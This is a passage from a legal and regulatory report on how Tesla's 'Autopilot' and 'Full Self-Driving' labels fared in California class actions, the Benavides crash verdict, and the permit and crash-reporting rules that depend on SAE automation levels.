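Tesla responded that only about 14,000 of the more than 11 million people who visited its website in December 2019 opened the Autopilot page. Lin was not persuaded, because most visitors to a carmaker's website are not buying Full Self-Driving, and the useful figure would have been the share of purchasers who saw the page. The data also left out the Model S and Model X pages, which had carried the same statement at times. These criticisms of Tesla's data are fair, but LoSavio had no figure of his own.

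The cross-country statement failed the same test. LoSavio had no evidence that it was ever on the website, and Musk had made it only four times. Musk's account had over 200 million followers, but his 2017 post drew about 300 engagements and his 2019 post about 2,300. Lin would not infer from the number of followers that buyers had seen a particular post.

Lin also rejected Tesla's disclaimers and its puffery argument as reasons to refuse class certification. The manuals and contracts called the system driver assistance, but they described what the car could do now, while the hardware statement was about what it would be able to do later. The website also said that self-driving features depended on validation and regulatory approval. A buyer could believe these disclaimers and still believe the hardware statement. LoSavio had evidence that Tesla never applied for approval to deploy a Level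 3 or higher vehicle in California, and Lin thought a jury could consider whether the website's wording had lulled customers into blaming regulators for a technical delay. A few customers had testified that they took the hardware statement as puffery, but Lin held that this did not matter because the test is how a reasonable person would understand it.

On 18 August 2025 Lin certified two classes of Californians who had paid separately for Full Self-Driving. Those classes could seek money, and a third class she certified could seek an order against future use of the statement. The classes covered only people who had bought before Tesla introduced an arbitration clause in May 2017 or who had later opted out of it. Lin left out people who had bought only Enhanced Autopilot because Tesla did not market that package as full self-driving.

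### The Ninth Circuit's reversal

On 16 October 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California and other western states, reversed the certification of all three classes. Ehsan (2026) explains in *Tesla Just Won in Court* that buyers could complete a purchase without visiting the Autopilot page, so the plaintiffs could not show that every member of the class had seen the statement. What each buyer saw would have to be decided individually, and there were too many such questions for one trial.

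The two courts disagreed about how much a judge may infer. Lin based her inference on how people behave when they spend a lot of money, but the appeal judges said it left a gap in the evidence. Tesla has a point, because some buyers will have decided after a test drive or on a friend's recommendation, and a class that includes them would compensate people for a sentence they never read. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Losavio v. Tesla Inc. Ninth Circuit* (2026) argued that the law rules out any class with a substantial number of such members. The plaintiffs' lawyers said the judges "did not fully appreciate the unique circumstances", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla’s Self-Driving Claims* (2026). They also have a point, because a company that advertises almost entirely through its own website will be hard to sue as a class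 if courts cannot assume that its customers read the website.

The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether the hardware statement was false. LoSavio's own claim continues before Lin, and the plaintiffs could propose a smaller class of people who can show they saw the statement. Other buyers can sue individually, but few will hire a lawyer to recover the price of a software package. The ruling is unpublished, so it does not bind courts in later cases. According to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*, the plaintiffs have asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case and clarify the standard for deceptive-advertising classes.

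### What a regulator does not have to prove

The DMV did not have to show that any particular person had opened a particular web page, because its case was about Tesla's conduct and its remedy was a change of wording, which is the same for everyone. LoSavio's case was about losses. A court that awards money to thousands of people needs to know that the misstatement reached them, and each of them may have read something different. The DMV's easier task also brought a narrower result, since Tesla changed its marketing but no customer received a refund.

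A class action about the product name itself would largely avoid the exposure problem, because nobody can buy a package called "Full Self-Driving" without seeing the words. That makes the name much more like a label than a page on a website. But the case would still face Tesla's other defence, since every buyer would also have seen whatever warnings appeared during the purchase. The warnings did not contradict the hardware statement, but Tesla had put that statement on a page that buyers could skip.

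Tesla argued in one case that no buyer could have missed its disclaimers and in the other that many buyers might have missed its promises. These positions are consistent if the disclaimers were part of the ordering process and the promises were not. They also suggest that a seller can reduce its exposure to class actions by putting its boldest claims where customers are likely, but not certain, to see them.

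### Investors, and courts abroad

On 2 December 2025, two weeks before the DMV's decision, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by two Michigan pension and benefit funds, which alleged that Tesla and Musk had deceived shareholders about the technology. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025) quotes the court's reading of Musk's safety claims. The court found that, fairly read, he had claimed that "a driver with the technology is safer than a driver without it", not that the software drove more safely than a human. Tesla had also stated that the software needed a "fully attentive driver". The investors had therefore not identified a false statement that they could sue over, as Perera (2025) also reports in *9th Circ. Tosses Tesla Investor Suit Over Self-Driving Tech*.

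The warning about an attentive driver thus helped Tesla against its investors but not before the DMV. The two cases involved different statements and different audiences. In a securities case, a court asks whether a specific statement was false or misleading in its context, and investors must detail the alleged fraud before they can obtain any documents from the company. The DMV's judge asked what an ordinary car buyer would understand from a name. A court can interpret a comparison between a supervised driver and an unsupervised one in the seller's favour, but the name "Full Self-Driving" left the judge little room to do so.

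Courts outside the United States have also reached different results. In July 2020 the Munich Regional Court barred Tesla from using the German equivalents of "Autopilot included" and "full potential for autonomous driving" in advertisements. The claimant was the Wettbewerbszentrale, a body funded by German business that brings unfair-competition cases. Like the DMV, it sought to stop the wording rather than recover a buyer's losses. Tesla appealed, so the 2020 judgment was not final. In Seoul, on 29 October 2026, a court ruled against 88 Tesla owners. Korean law and procedure differ from California's, so the owners' defeat is weak evidence of how an American court would treat buyers who sued together without forming a class.

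## How a label shifts blame after a crash

After a crash, a court has to divide the blame between the driver and the carmaker. The product's name can matter even if the injured person never heard it, because it is evidence of what drivers were likely to expect of the car and of whether the carmaker should have planned for drivers who stopped paying attention. The name "Autopilot" mattered in roughly this way in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Insurance Journal describes the verdict in that case as the first by a federal jury on a fatal Autopilot crash.

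### What the driver expected

George McGee bought a 2019 Model S partly for help on the 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo. On 25 April 2019 he was a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road, with Autopilot on. The system limited its cruise control to 45 mph on such roads, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

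Judge Beth Bloom noted in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. The car gave McGee no audible alert about them and never applied its emergency brakes. McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph.

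McGee testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that he was responsible for the car at all times, and that it would not stop at signs or traffic lights. But he also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes, and he expected it to stop for a parked car. He understood that he was the driver but overestimated what the car would do if he failed to drive it. The "AutonoDrive" group in Singer and Jenness's experiment showed a similar pattern.

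It is unclear how much of McGee's belief came from the name. He said it came from information in the car and probably from online videos, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel. He did not think Elon Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy. There was no evidence that he had seen Tesla's 2016 promotional video, which told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the video later turned out to be staged.

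### Why the false-promise claim failed

Benavides's family and Angulo brought four claims against Tesla and also asked for punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. On 26 June 2025 Bloom decided which of these had enough evidence to go to a jury.

Bloom dismissed the claim for negligent misrepresentation, which dealt most directly with what Tesla had told people. Under Florida law, the person suing must have relied on the false statement. Benavides and Angulo were standing beside a parked car, and nothing suggested that Tesla's statements had reached them. Their lawyers argued that McGee's reliance should be enough because his mistake injured them, and cited decisions from California and several other states that allow such claims. Bloom held that Florida law was clear and did not follow those decisions.

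Florida law seriously limits how much a misleading name can matter in an injury case. Even if Tesla had called the feature "Drives Itself" and McGee had believed it completely, the two people he hit would have had no claim for negligent misrepresentation.

The manufacturing claim failed because nobody had evidence that McGee's car differed from its design, a reason unrelated to the name. A manufacturing defect is a fault in one particular item, such as a badly welded joint. The plaintiffs asked Bloom to hold off because experts had not settled whether mistakes in AI software count as manufacturing or design defects. She refused because the plaintiffs still had to show that something had gone wrong with this car.

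### How the name entered the warning claim

Bloom discussed the name "Autopilot" most directly when she let the jury hear the failure-to-warn claim. A maker has no duty to warn of an obvious danger, and Tesla argued that every licensed driver knows it is dangerous not to watch the road, with or without Autopilot.

Bloom thought that Tesla had framed the question wrongly, because the danger at issue was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision. She found that reasonable people could disagree about whether that danger was obvious. Her first reason, which drew on the plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings, was that the name "Autopilot" arguably implied that the car was more autonomous, or at least more capable, than it was. She also cited Musk's claim that Teslas on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers, and a survey that Tesla had commissioned in Germany.

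The survey is weaker evidence than she suggests. She wrote that a "significant number" of consumers thought the name meant a car could drive itself, but 47 of the 675 drivers surveyed, or 7%, thought so.

Whether a danger is obvious depends on what a reasonable person would think, so it did not matter whether McGee had heard Musk's statements. This is the main difference from the misrepresentation claim. Evidence about a product's name and advertising can help an injured bystander even if neither the bystander nor the driver relied on any particular statement.

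Tesla could still have won this part of the case if its warnings had been good enough. The messages on the car's screen told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but they did not mention injury or death. Bloom therefore treated them as closer to instructions than warnings. The owner's manual repeatedly mentioned both, and she said its warnings appeared to be clear, but McGee had not read them. In Florida that would normally end the claim, because a better-worded warning cannot help someone who does not read it. But Cummings had testified that the electronic manual was hard to get at on the car's touchscreen, and Bloom left the jury to decide whether that was Tesla's fault.

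### Foreseeable inattention

On the design claim, the plaintiffs' experts said that Autopilot should not have worked on roads it was not designed for, that it monitored drivers poorly, and that it should have braked or sounded an alert when it detected the obstacles. Tesla's own manual restricted the steering feature to motorways and similar roads, but the car let McGee use it on Card Sound Road.

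Tesla replied that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. But under Florida law an injury can have several causes, and a manufacturer must guard against carelessness it can foresee. If drivers predictably relax when Autopilot is on, the manufacturer has to design for that risk, and a driver's negligence in relaxing does not relieve it of liability.

A product's name can support this argument. The plaintiffs said that Tesla had led drivers to expect Autopilot to protect them from the consequences of carelessness. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, had concluded that the name "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control" and noted that other carmakers generally used more conservative words such as "assist". NHTSA reached this view years after the crash, so it is better evidence of how drivers understand the name than of what Tesla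 knew in 2019.

In her reasoning on design, Bloom relied on the experts' evidence that the system made drivers complacent and that Tesla had not restricted where they could use it. She did not rely on the name. Much of the other evidence of foreseeability was more specific than the name. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" in three months, in which the car shut off Autopilot because he was not paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On his last drive he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla's system had recorded all of this but did little to restrict his use.

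Both sides agreed that Autopilot was a Level 2 system, and Tesla argued that at Level 2 the driver alone decides when and where to use a feature. The Level 2 label therefore supported blaming McGee, while the name "Autopilot" supported blaming Tesla. The Level 2 label is more accurate, but it describes how the driver and the system are supposed to divide the work, so it is poor evidence that drivers actually divide it that way.

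### Punitive damages and Musk's statements

Florida allows punitive damages against a carmaker only if it showed a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. Bloom found enough evidence for a jury to consider whether Tesla had done so. After a fatal crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that carmakers restrict systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla had not done this, although one of the experts said it had the technology. Bloom also pointed to public statements by Tesla that arguably misrepresented Autopilot's risks and limits.

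Here, unlike in the warning claim, such statements are relevant to the company's state of mind, because a company that praises a system's safety while knowing of a danger looks worse than one that says nothing.

Musk's exact words therefore matter. According to Bloom's summary, he claimed in an interview two days before the crash that Autopilot did not need driver monitoring. But in the passage she quoted, Musk said he thought the system would need to detect hands on the wheel "for at least six months or something like that". His forecast was too optimistic, but he conceded that drivers still needed monitoring at the time. After the verdict, Tesla objected that the plaintiffs should not have been allowed to use his past statements about autonomy at all, as Hawkins reported in *Tesla asks court to toss wrongful death verdict*. The objection has some force because McGee did not rely on those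 statements, but it does not answer Bloom's point that whether a danger is obvious depends on what an average consumer would think.

### The verdict in numbers

On 1 August 2025, the jury put total compensatory damages at about $129 million and assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). Tesla's share was therefore about $42.6 million, of which $19.5 million went to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. McGee had already settled with both. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

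Each percentage point of fault was worth $1.29 million, so if the name had shifted ten points from McGee to Tesla, Tesla would have owed another $12.9 million, about 5% of what it has to pay. Punitive damages make up 82% of that total, so evidence about Tesla's state of mind could have been worth far more than evidence about how to divide the fault.

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict. In February 2026 she refused, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists the appeal as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla.

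Much of the dispute on appeal is about the punitive award. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Bloom applied that cap to the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that she should have applied it only to Tesla's share. It points out that under her approach, a company that was 1% at fault for $1 million of harm would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. The Chamber also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages in a case like this to about the same amount as compensatory damages.

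| Possible ruling on punitive damages | Compensatory | Punitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uphold the award | $42.6m | $200.0m | $242.6m |
| Apply the cap to Tesla's share | $42.6m | $127.7m | $170.3m |
| Limit to a one-to-one ratio | $42.6m | $42.6m | $85.1m |
| Remove them entirely | $42.6m | $0 | $42.6m |

The last result is a real possibility because of *Tesla v. Banner*, a case about another fatal Autopilot crash in Florida in 2019. In February 2025 a state appeals court refused to allow punitive damages against Tesla, finding that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and complied with industry standards. Federal courts normally follow state appeals courts on questions of state law. Bloom distinguished *Banner* because the court had ruled at an earlier stage, without evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise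 law group, replies that the facts are materially similar and that Tesla kept refining its warnings and safety features, which is hard to reconcile with recklessness. The punitive award looks like the most vulnerable part of the verdict.

### Tesla's case on liability

Tesla also argues that it should not be liable at all. McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down, and told the police that he had dropped his phone and run the stop sign. Before first using the steering feature, he had to use the touchscreen to accept its limits, and the car reminded him of them each time he turned it on. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed an alert that the cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. Both sides agreed that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree, but disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking.

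The plaintiffs' experts made some useful concessions to Tesla. Alan Moore accepted that McGee could have been distracted by his phone and crashed without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. Cummings admitted that she had no study or data showing that the name confused users. (The IIHS survey described earlier is evidence of exactly that, although it says nothing about how McGee understood the name.)

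The Chamber's broader argument is about incentives. The plaintiffs said the Model S also needed a restriction on where Autopilot would work, camera-based monitoring of the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber says that nobody claims every car needs all three, so Tesla would have been safer from lawsuits if it had offered no driver assistance.

This concern is fair for braking, because a more sensitive system would also brake for hazards that are not there. It is less persuasive for the other two features, which were both feasible in 2019. Cadillac's Super Cruise already restricted where drivers could use it and watched their eyes with a camera. A car that steers itself also gives its driver more opportunity to look away than an ordinary car does, which is a reason to expect its maker to monitor the driver more closely.

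### Misrepresentation claims in California

Misrepresentation claims have gone further in California. In March 2025 a court there let a fraudulent misrepresentation claim go to trial in *Maldonado v. Tesla*, over a 2019 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit another vehicle and killed a 15-year-old boy inside it. Like Benavides and Angulo, he had no connection to the Tesla or its advertising. But this claim alleged fraud, and Bloom herself observed that liability for fraud extends further than liability for a careless misstatement. Tesla settled before a jury decided the case.

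In a second case, the driver Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in February 2023 when his Tesla Model S, travelling at about 70 mph with Autopilot on, hit a fire engine parked across a motorway in Contra Costa County. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), says that in May 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria allowed a fraudulent-misrepresentation claim to proceed and called the name "Autopilot" misleading. The report gets the date of the *Benavides* verdict wrong, so its other details may be wrong too. A judge who lets a claim proceed has usually decided only that a jury could agree with it. Tesla settled this case too, by September 2026, on confidential terms.

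Both cases settled, so no jury decided whether the name was fraudulent. In 2023 two California juries found for Tesla in Autopilot cases, and after the first trial jurors said that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car did not drive itself. A jury can therefore hear the name "Autopilot" and still blame the driver. *Benavides* may have ended differently partly because of the evidence about strikeouts and road restrictions, or because the victims were bystanders who had accepted no warnings.

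### The name or the design?

Nobody can say exactly how much of the *Benavides* verdict was due to the label and how much to the design. The trial was only about strict liability (liability for a defective product without proof of negligence), and the Washington Legal Foundation notes that the jury made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability. According to CBT News, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, emphasised that Tesla had misrepresented Autopilot but also condemned its "reckless and unsafe deployment".

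If Tesla had sold the same system as "Driving Assistant", McGee might have trusted it a little less. But he would still have had three months of experience with a car that steered itself, and he could still have used it on Card Sound Road and reset it after every strikeout. The design claim and the NTSB's recommendation would have been almost unaffected, but the plaintiffs would have had more trouble showing that the danger was not obvious.

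If Tesla had kept the name but blocked Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, McGee could not have turned it on where he crashed. He might have dropped his phone anyway, but he would have known that he was steering. Moore's proposed week-long suspension after three strikeouts would probably also have kept him from using Autopilot that day.

The design therefore probably explains more of the finding that Tesla helped cause the crash than the name does. The name and Musk's statements may have mattered more for the punitive damages, which depend on how the jury judged Tesla's conduct. But the plaintiffs also accused Tesla of keeping crash data from the police, which could also have affected those damages. Electrek reports that in October 2025, after the verdict, Bloom sanctioned the company for "willful" violations over data that it had told the plaintiffs did not exist. A carmaker that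 responded to *Benavides* only by renaming its product would still be open to most of the plaintiffs' arguments.

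## How the chosen label decides which driving rules apply

A carmaker can sell a feature under one description and register it under another. Advertising law applies to what a product name suggests to buyers, while licensing law applies a technical definition that usually doesn't include the name. Tesla has therefore sold "Full Self-Driving" while telling California that the same software is driver assistance and needs no autonomous-vehicle permit. In *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith finds broad agreement among developers and regulators, including Tesla, that "self-driving" correctly describes only a system whose user need not pay attention. By that usage, Tesla's product name describes a car that does need a permit.

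### California's definition and the duties attached to it

California's Vehicle Code, as reproduced in LegalFina's *Section § 38750*, defines "autonomous technology" as technology that can drive a vehicle without a human physically controlling or monitoring it. An "autonomous vehicle" has this technology built in and meets SAE International's definition of Level 3, 4 or 5. The Code expressly excludes adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and "other similar systems" that cannot drive the car without "the active control or monitoring of a human operator". Tesla (2025) quoted this exclusion in a filing to the state.

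A maker whose car meets the definition needs a permit from the DMV. Under rules that the DMV approved on 28 April 2026, the maker must test the car with a safety driver and then without one, covering 50,000 miles in each phase for a light vehicle, before it can apply to deploy the car (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). The maker must also describe its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

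During testing, the maker reports every month its mileage, each system failure that made a test driver take over, and each time a driverless car became stuck. It must also report hard braking, which the DMV defines as a loss of speed of at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for half a second or more, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or higher. The DMV used to require a report whenever a test driver switched the system off. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that it dropped this requirement because drivers often switched the system off as a routine precaution.

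To carry paying passengers, a maker also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger carriers. CPUC's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026) describes how the maker first gets its DMV permit, then applies to the CPUC for a charter-party permit and joins one of the commission's autonomous-vehicle programmes. A maker of a Level 2 car needs only the charter-party permit, and avoids the DMV permit, the test miles and the monthly reports.

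### What Tesla told the DMV

The DMV had been asking Tesla about its software since late 2019, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). In October 2020 Tesla released a trial version of "Autosteer on City Streets", the Full Self-Driving feature for ordinary urban roads, to around 1,000 vehicles. The DMV wanted to know whether Tesla was testing an autonomous vehicle without the right permit.

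Tesla's associate general counsel, Eric Williams, replied that City Streets "continues to firmly root the vehicle in SAE Level 2 capability", quoted in Zeus News' *Tesla Admits Current 'Full Self-Driving Beta' Will Always Be a Level 2*. Tesla also listed what the software could not recognise or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones, bad weather and unmapped roads. In a December letter quoted by Carscoops, Williams wrote that no feature made the cars autonomous, "whether singularly or collectively". This closely follows the California DMV's rules at the time, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), which excluded systems that could not, "singularly or in combination", drive without a person's active monitoring.

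The list of weaknesses shows that the software needed a human, but it doesn't establish its automation level, because an unfinished Level 4 prototype would have weaknesses too. Tesla's statement about the full release is more important. Pixel Envy quotes the company's expectation that the release would be "largely unchanged", without enhancements that would shift responsibility for the whole driving task to the system. Electrek pointed out that Elon Musk was meanwhile saying the Full Self-Driving package would become a Level 5 system by the end of the year. Both statements could be true only if Level 5 was to come from something other than City Streets, and few buyers would have drawn that distinction.

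### A taxi service with a human in the driver's seat

Tesla now carries paying passengers in California under a charter-party permit, the kind that limousine companies hold, according to *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (EVXL, 2026). Tesla (2026) told the CPUC in January that it lacked the permits to run autonomous rides, and that a safety driver sat in the driver's seat on every trip, using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) at Level 2. *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？* (洗车日, 2026) reports that Tesla was still missing from the CPUC's list of autonomous permit holders in early December. This article is AI-generated and therefore weak evidence, but it agrees with Tesla's filing. It adds that Tesla has served San José's airport since October 2025, because airport restrictions on driverless cars did not apply to cars that legally counted as chauffeured.

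Competitors have asked the CPUC to narrow the gap between its rules for Level 2 systems and those for autonomous services. Waymo proposed that companies using Level 2 systems for paid rides should file the same quarterly reports as autonomous services with a driver on board, covering trip times, locations and mileage. Uber proposed rules on how such companies describe their cars. Both have a commercial interest in stricter rules for a rival, but their proposals may still have merit.

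Tesla replied that Waymo's proposal would "conflate distinct technologies" and discourage the use of a safety feature. It said the two kinds of car are "wholly distinct" because a Level 2 car must have a human in the driver's seat who is ready to take control. But California's first-stage permit requires the same when a company tests a Level 4 prototype, so the difference between the two cars is what the company designed the software to become.

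Tesla responded to Uber's proposal by saying that the state already had enough law against misleading names, and cited the DMV's power to enforce it. Tesla repeated this in January 2026, then sued two weeks later to overturn the DMV's finding that Tesla's own names were misleading. The two positions are consistent, since an agency can misapply an adequate law, but the lawsuit gives the CPUC less reason to rely on Tesla's assurance. The CPUC's September 2026 proposed decision deals with exemptions, airports and cars built without driver controls, and its list of issues does not include Level 2 rides.

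By contrast, the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) reports that in August the state authorised Tesla to run up to 5,000 "fully autonomous vehicles" around Las Vegas in its first year, compared with 1,000 for Waymo. The two positions are legally compatible because an automation level applies to a feature, not to a company.

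### The case for design intent

Tesla's position depends on the rule in SAE International's J3016 that a feature's level follows from what its maker designed it to do. The best argument for this rule is that the maker knows things nobody can learn by watching the car, such as which failures the system can detect, which parts have a backup, and which roads its engineers never tested.

Suppose a car needs a human rescue once in every 1,000 trips. An inspector who rides along for 100 trips has about a 90% chance of seeing no rescue, and might reasonably conclude that the car drives itself. Yet if 10,000 owners each made two trips a day, their cars would need about 20 rescues a day. If the car were classified as self-driving based on the inspector's observations, those owners would be told they could stop watching the road.

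Drivers also need one clear duty. If a car's level rose whenever its performance improved, owners would have to work out after each software update whether they still had to pay attention. A fixed declaration by the maker avoids this, and it lets the maker know which rules apply before it sells the car.

Classifying vehicles by design intent can also help the regulator. It keeps a Level 4 prototype under the testing rules, whereas a test based only on present ability would exempt the prototype because it could not yet drive safely alone.

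### The case against it

Critics reply that the rule lets the maker choose its own regulator. Law professor William Widen and safety specialist Philip Koopman argue in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?* that Tesla avoided state supervision by choosing its own classification. On his blog, Safe Autonomy (2021), Koopman calls this the "Level 2 loophole", in which a company puts an autonomous test platform on public roads and calls it driver assistance.

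Widen and Koopman accept that a feature's level depends on design intent, but argue that this counts against Tesla. Koopman (2021) reasons that if Tesla meant the feature eventually to work without a human driver to ensure safety, it was already Level 4 under J3016, so Tesla's customers were acting as test drivers for an autonomous vehicle. Widen and Koopman conclude that this would have broken California's rules, and they urge state transport departments to treat the software as Level 3 or 4.

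The weak point is deciding what counts as "the feature". Tesla can say that City Streets was a finished Level 2 product and that its driverless software is a separate product. Tesla has since reported a million miles of unsupervised driving by its robotaxis, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab hits the road as Robotaxi fleet reaches 'one million miles'*. If those cars run a descendant of City Streets, Koopman's reading of Tesla's purpose looks more plausible now. But J3016 gives no obvious way to tell when a series of updates has turned one feature into another.

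Self-classification also affects who faces prosecution. JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023) discusses two crashes in which automation controlled the steering, speed and brakes. Prosecutors charged the human operators on the theory that they were ultimately responsible. They did not excuse the operators for automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. A maker that declares its system Level 2 therefore stays outside the permit system and leaves its customer answerable for the driving.

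The two sides are partly arguing about different uses of the maker's declaration. The maker's superior knowledge and the need for one clear duty are good reasons to let the declaration decide when the driver must watch the road, but much weaker reasons to let it decide whether the maker needs a permit. A state could hold the driver to the Level 2 instruction to watch the road and still require the maker to report on a car that finds its own way across a city.

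### California's new wording

California's April 2026 rules keep the SAE levels but give less weight to the manufacturer's declaration. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, an autonomous vehicle is one "capable or designed with the goal of" operating at Level 3, 4 or 5. To decide whether a car qualifies, the DMV may rely on any relevant information, such as demonstrations by the manufacturer, reports from other agencies and media sources. A car can still be an autonomous test vehicle under the rules if a person is monitoring it.

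The DMV can therefore investigate design intent, which is considerably better than accepting a letter from the company's lawyer. If a company tells the agency that its software will always need supervision but tells investors that it will soon run taxis without drivers, the DMV can weigh the two statements against each other.

The definition is still open to dispute. One sentence requires the vehicle to be "capable of" operating without human monitoring, but the next accepts a vehicle designed with that goal. A maker of immature software would rely on the first sentence to argue that its vehicle is not autonomous. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) records that the DMV deleted the driver-assistance exclusion from its own definition. A maker could still invoke the exclusion in the Vehicle Code, which takes precedence over a regulation.

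### Federal crash reports

The same classification determines which crashes the public hears about. Since June 2025, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has required named companies to report certain crashes in which automation was on at any point from 30 seconds before impact onward. The order requires more reporting for automated driving systems than for Level 2 systems.

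| Most serious result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | Report within five days |
| Property damage above $1,000 | No report | Report by the middle of the next month |

If a driverless taxi hits a parked van and the van has to be towed, the company must report the crash within five days. If a Level 2 car does the same, and no one is injured and no airbag deploys, the company need not report it. A simple count of reports will therefore make automated driving look worse than driver assistance, even if the two crash equally often. When Tesla opposed Waymo's proposal, it told the CPUC that the agency could instead consult NHTSA's reports on Level 2 crashes. Those reports would cover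 the serious crashes but not the minor ones that an autonomous service has to disclose.

NHTSA treats a prototype as automated driving if its maker intends it "to function as an Automated Driving System in its mature form", even if a safety operator is on board. Like J3016, this rule depends on the maker's intention, but a false report can bring civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. NHTSA says that under earlier versions of the order, some companies reported Level 2 systems as automated driving, and others reported automated driving systems as Level 2. Outsiders may struggle to spot such errors because a company can ask NHTSA to keep confidential the system's version, the crash narrative and whether the car was within its operational design domain.

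The order was issued in 2025 and runs for three years. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* reports that NHTSA also planned a permanent rule. It says the order expires in April 2026, but that may be the expiry date of the separate clearance that federal agencies need to collect information. In 2026 NHTSA applied to reinstate this clearance for three years, and its application, *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, keeps both categories.

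### "Level 2+"

Carmakers and their suppliers often use "Level 2+" for supervised systems that do more than keep the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, for example by driving hands-free or following a route through a city. J3016 does not allow the term. NHTSA's order adopts SAE International's definition of Level 2 exactly, so the agency treats a "Level 2+" car as a Level 2 car, and the label neither adds to the maker's duties nor reduces the driver's.

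The driver's job may even get harder. Koopman argues that the safety of Level 2 depends on whether the human can intervene effectively, and a person who has had nothing to do for weeks is poorly prepared to do so. His *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (Safe Autonomy, 2024) proposes legally defining Level 2+ as a Level 2 system that can also change the car's route at junctions or interchanges, and having regulators treat it like Level 3.

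Anyone can see whether a car turns at a junction by itself, so this test doesn't require investigating the maker's intentions. But it would miss some dangerous uses, because it would exclude a system that only keeps a car in its lane, even if the driver used it on a dark road ending in a T-junction, as in *Benavides*. Koopman (2023) offered Congress a broader term, "computer driver", for any computer that steers on a sustained basis. That would cover lane-keeping systems, but a permit requirement based on it would also apply to many ordinary family cars.

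### One car under three tests

In October 2026 Stellantis and the software company Wayve demonstrated supervised, hands-free driving from door to door in prototypes of a small Fiat and a Maserati, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. Suppose a carmaker sells a similar car that drives from the owner's house to the office, handles junctions and traffic lights on the way, and parks itself. The owner has to keep watching and be ready to step in at any moment.

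| Test | What decides the answer | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Design intent | The maker designed the feature to rely on the owner's supervision | Level 2 |
| Observed behaviour | The car steers, brakes, turns and parks for the whole trip | Looks like Level 4; "Level 2+" under Koopman's proposal |
| Who must react in an emergency | The owner, immediately and without an alert | Level 2 |

The first answer changes if the maker is using its customers' cars to develop a driverless taxi. The same car on the same trip could then count as a Level 4 prototype under test, even though a passenger would notice no difference.

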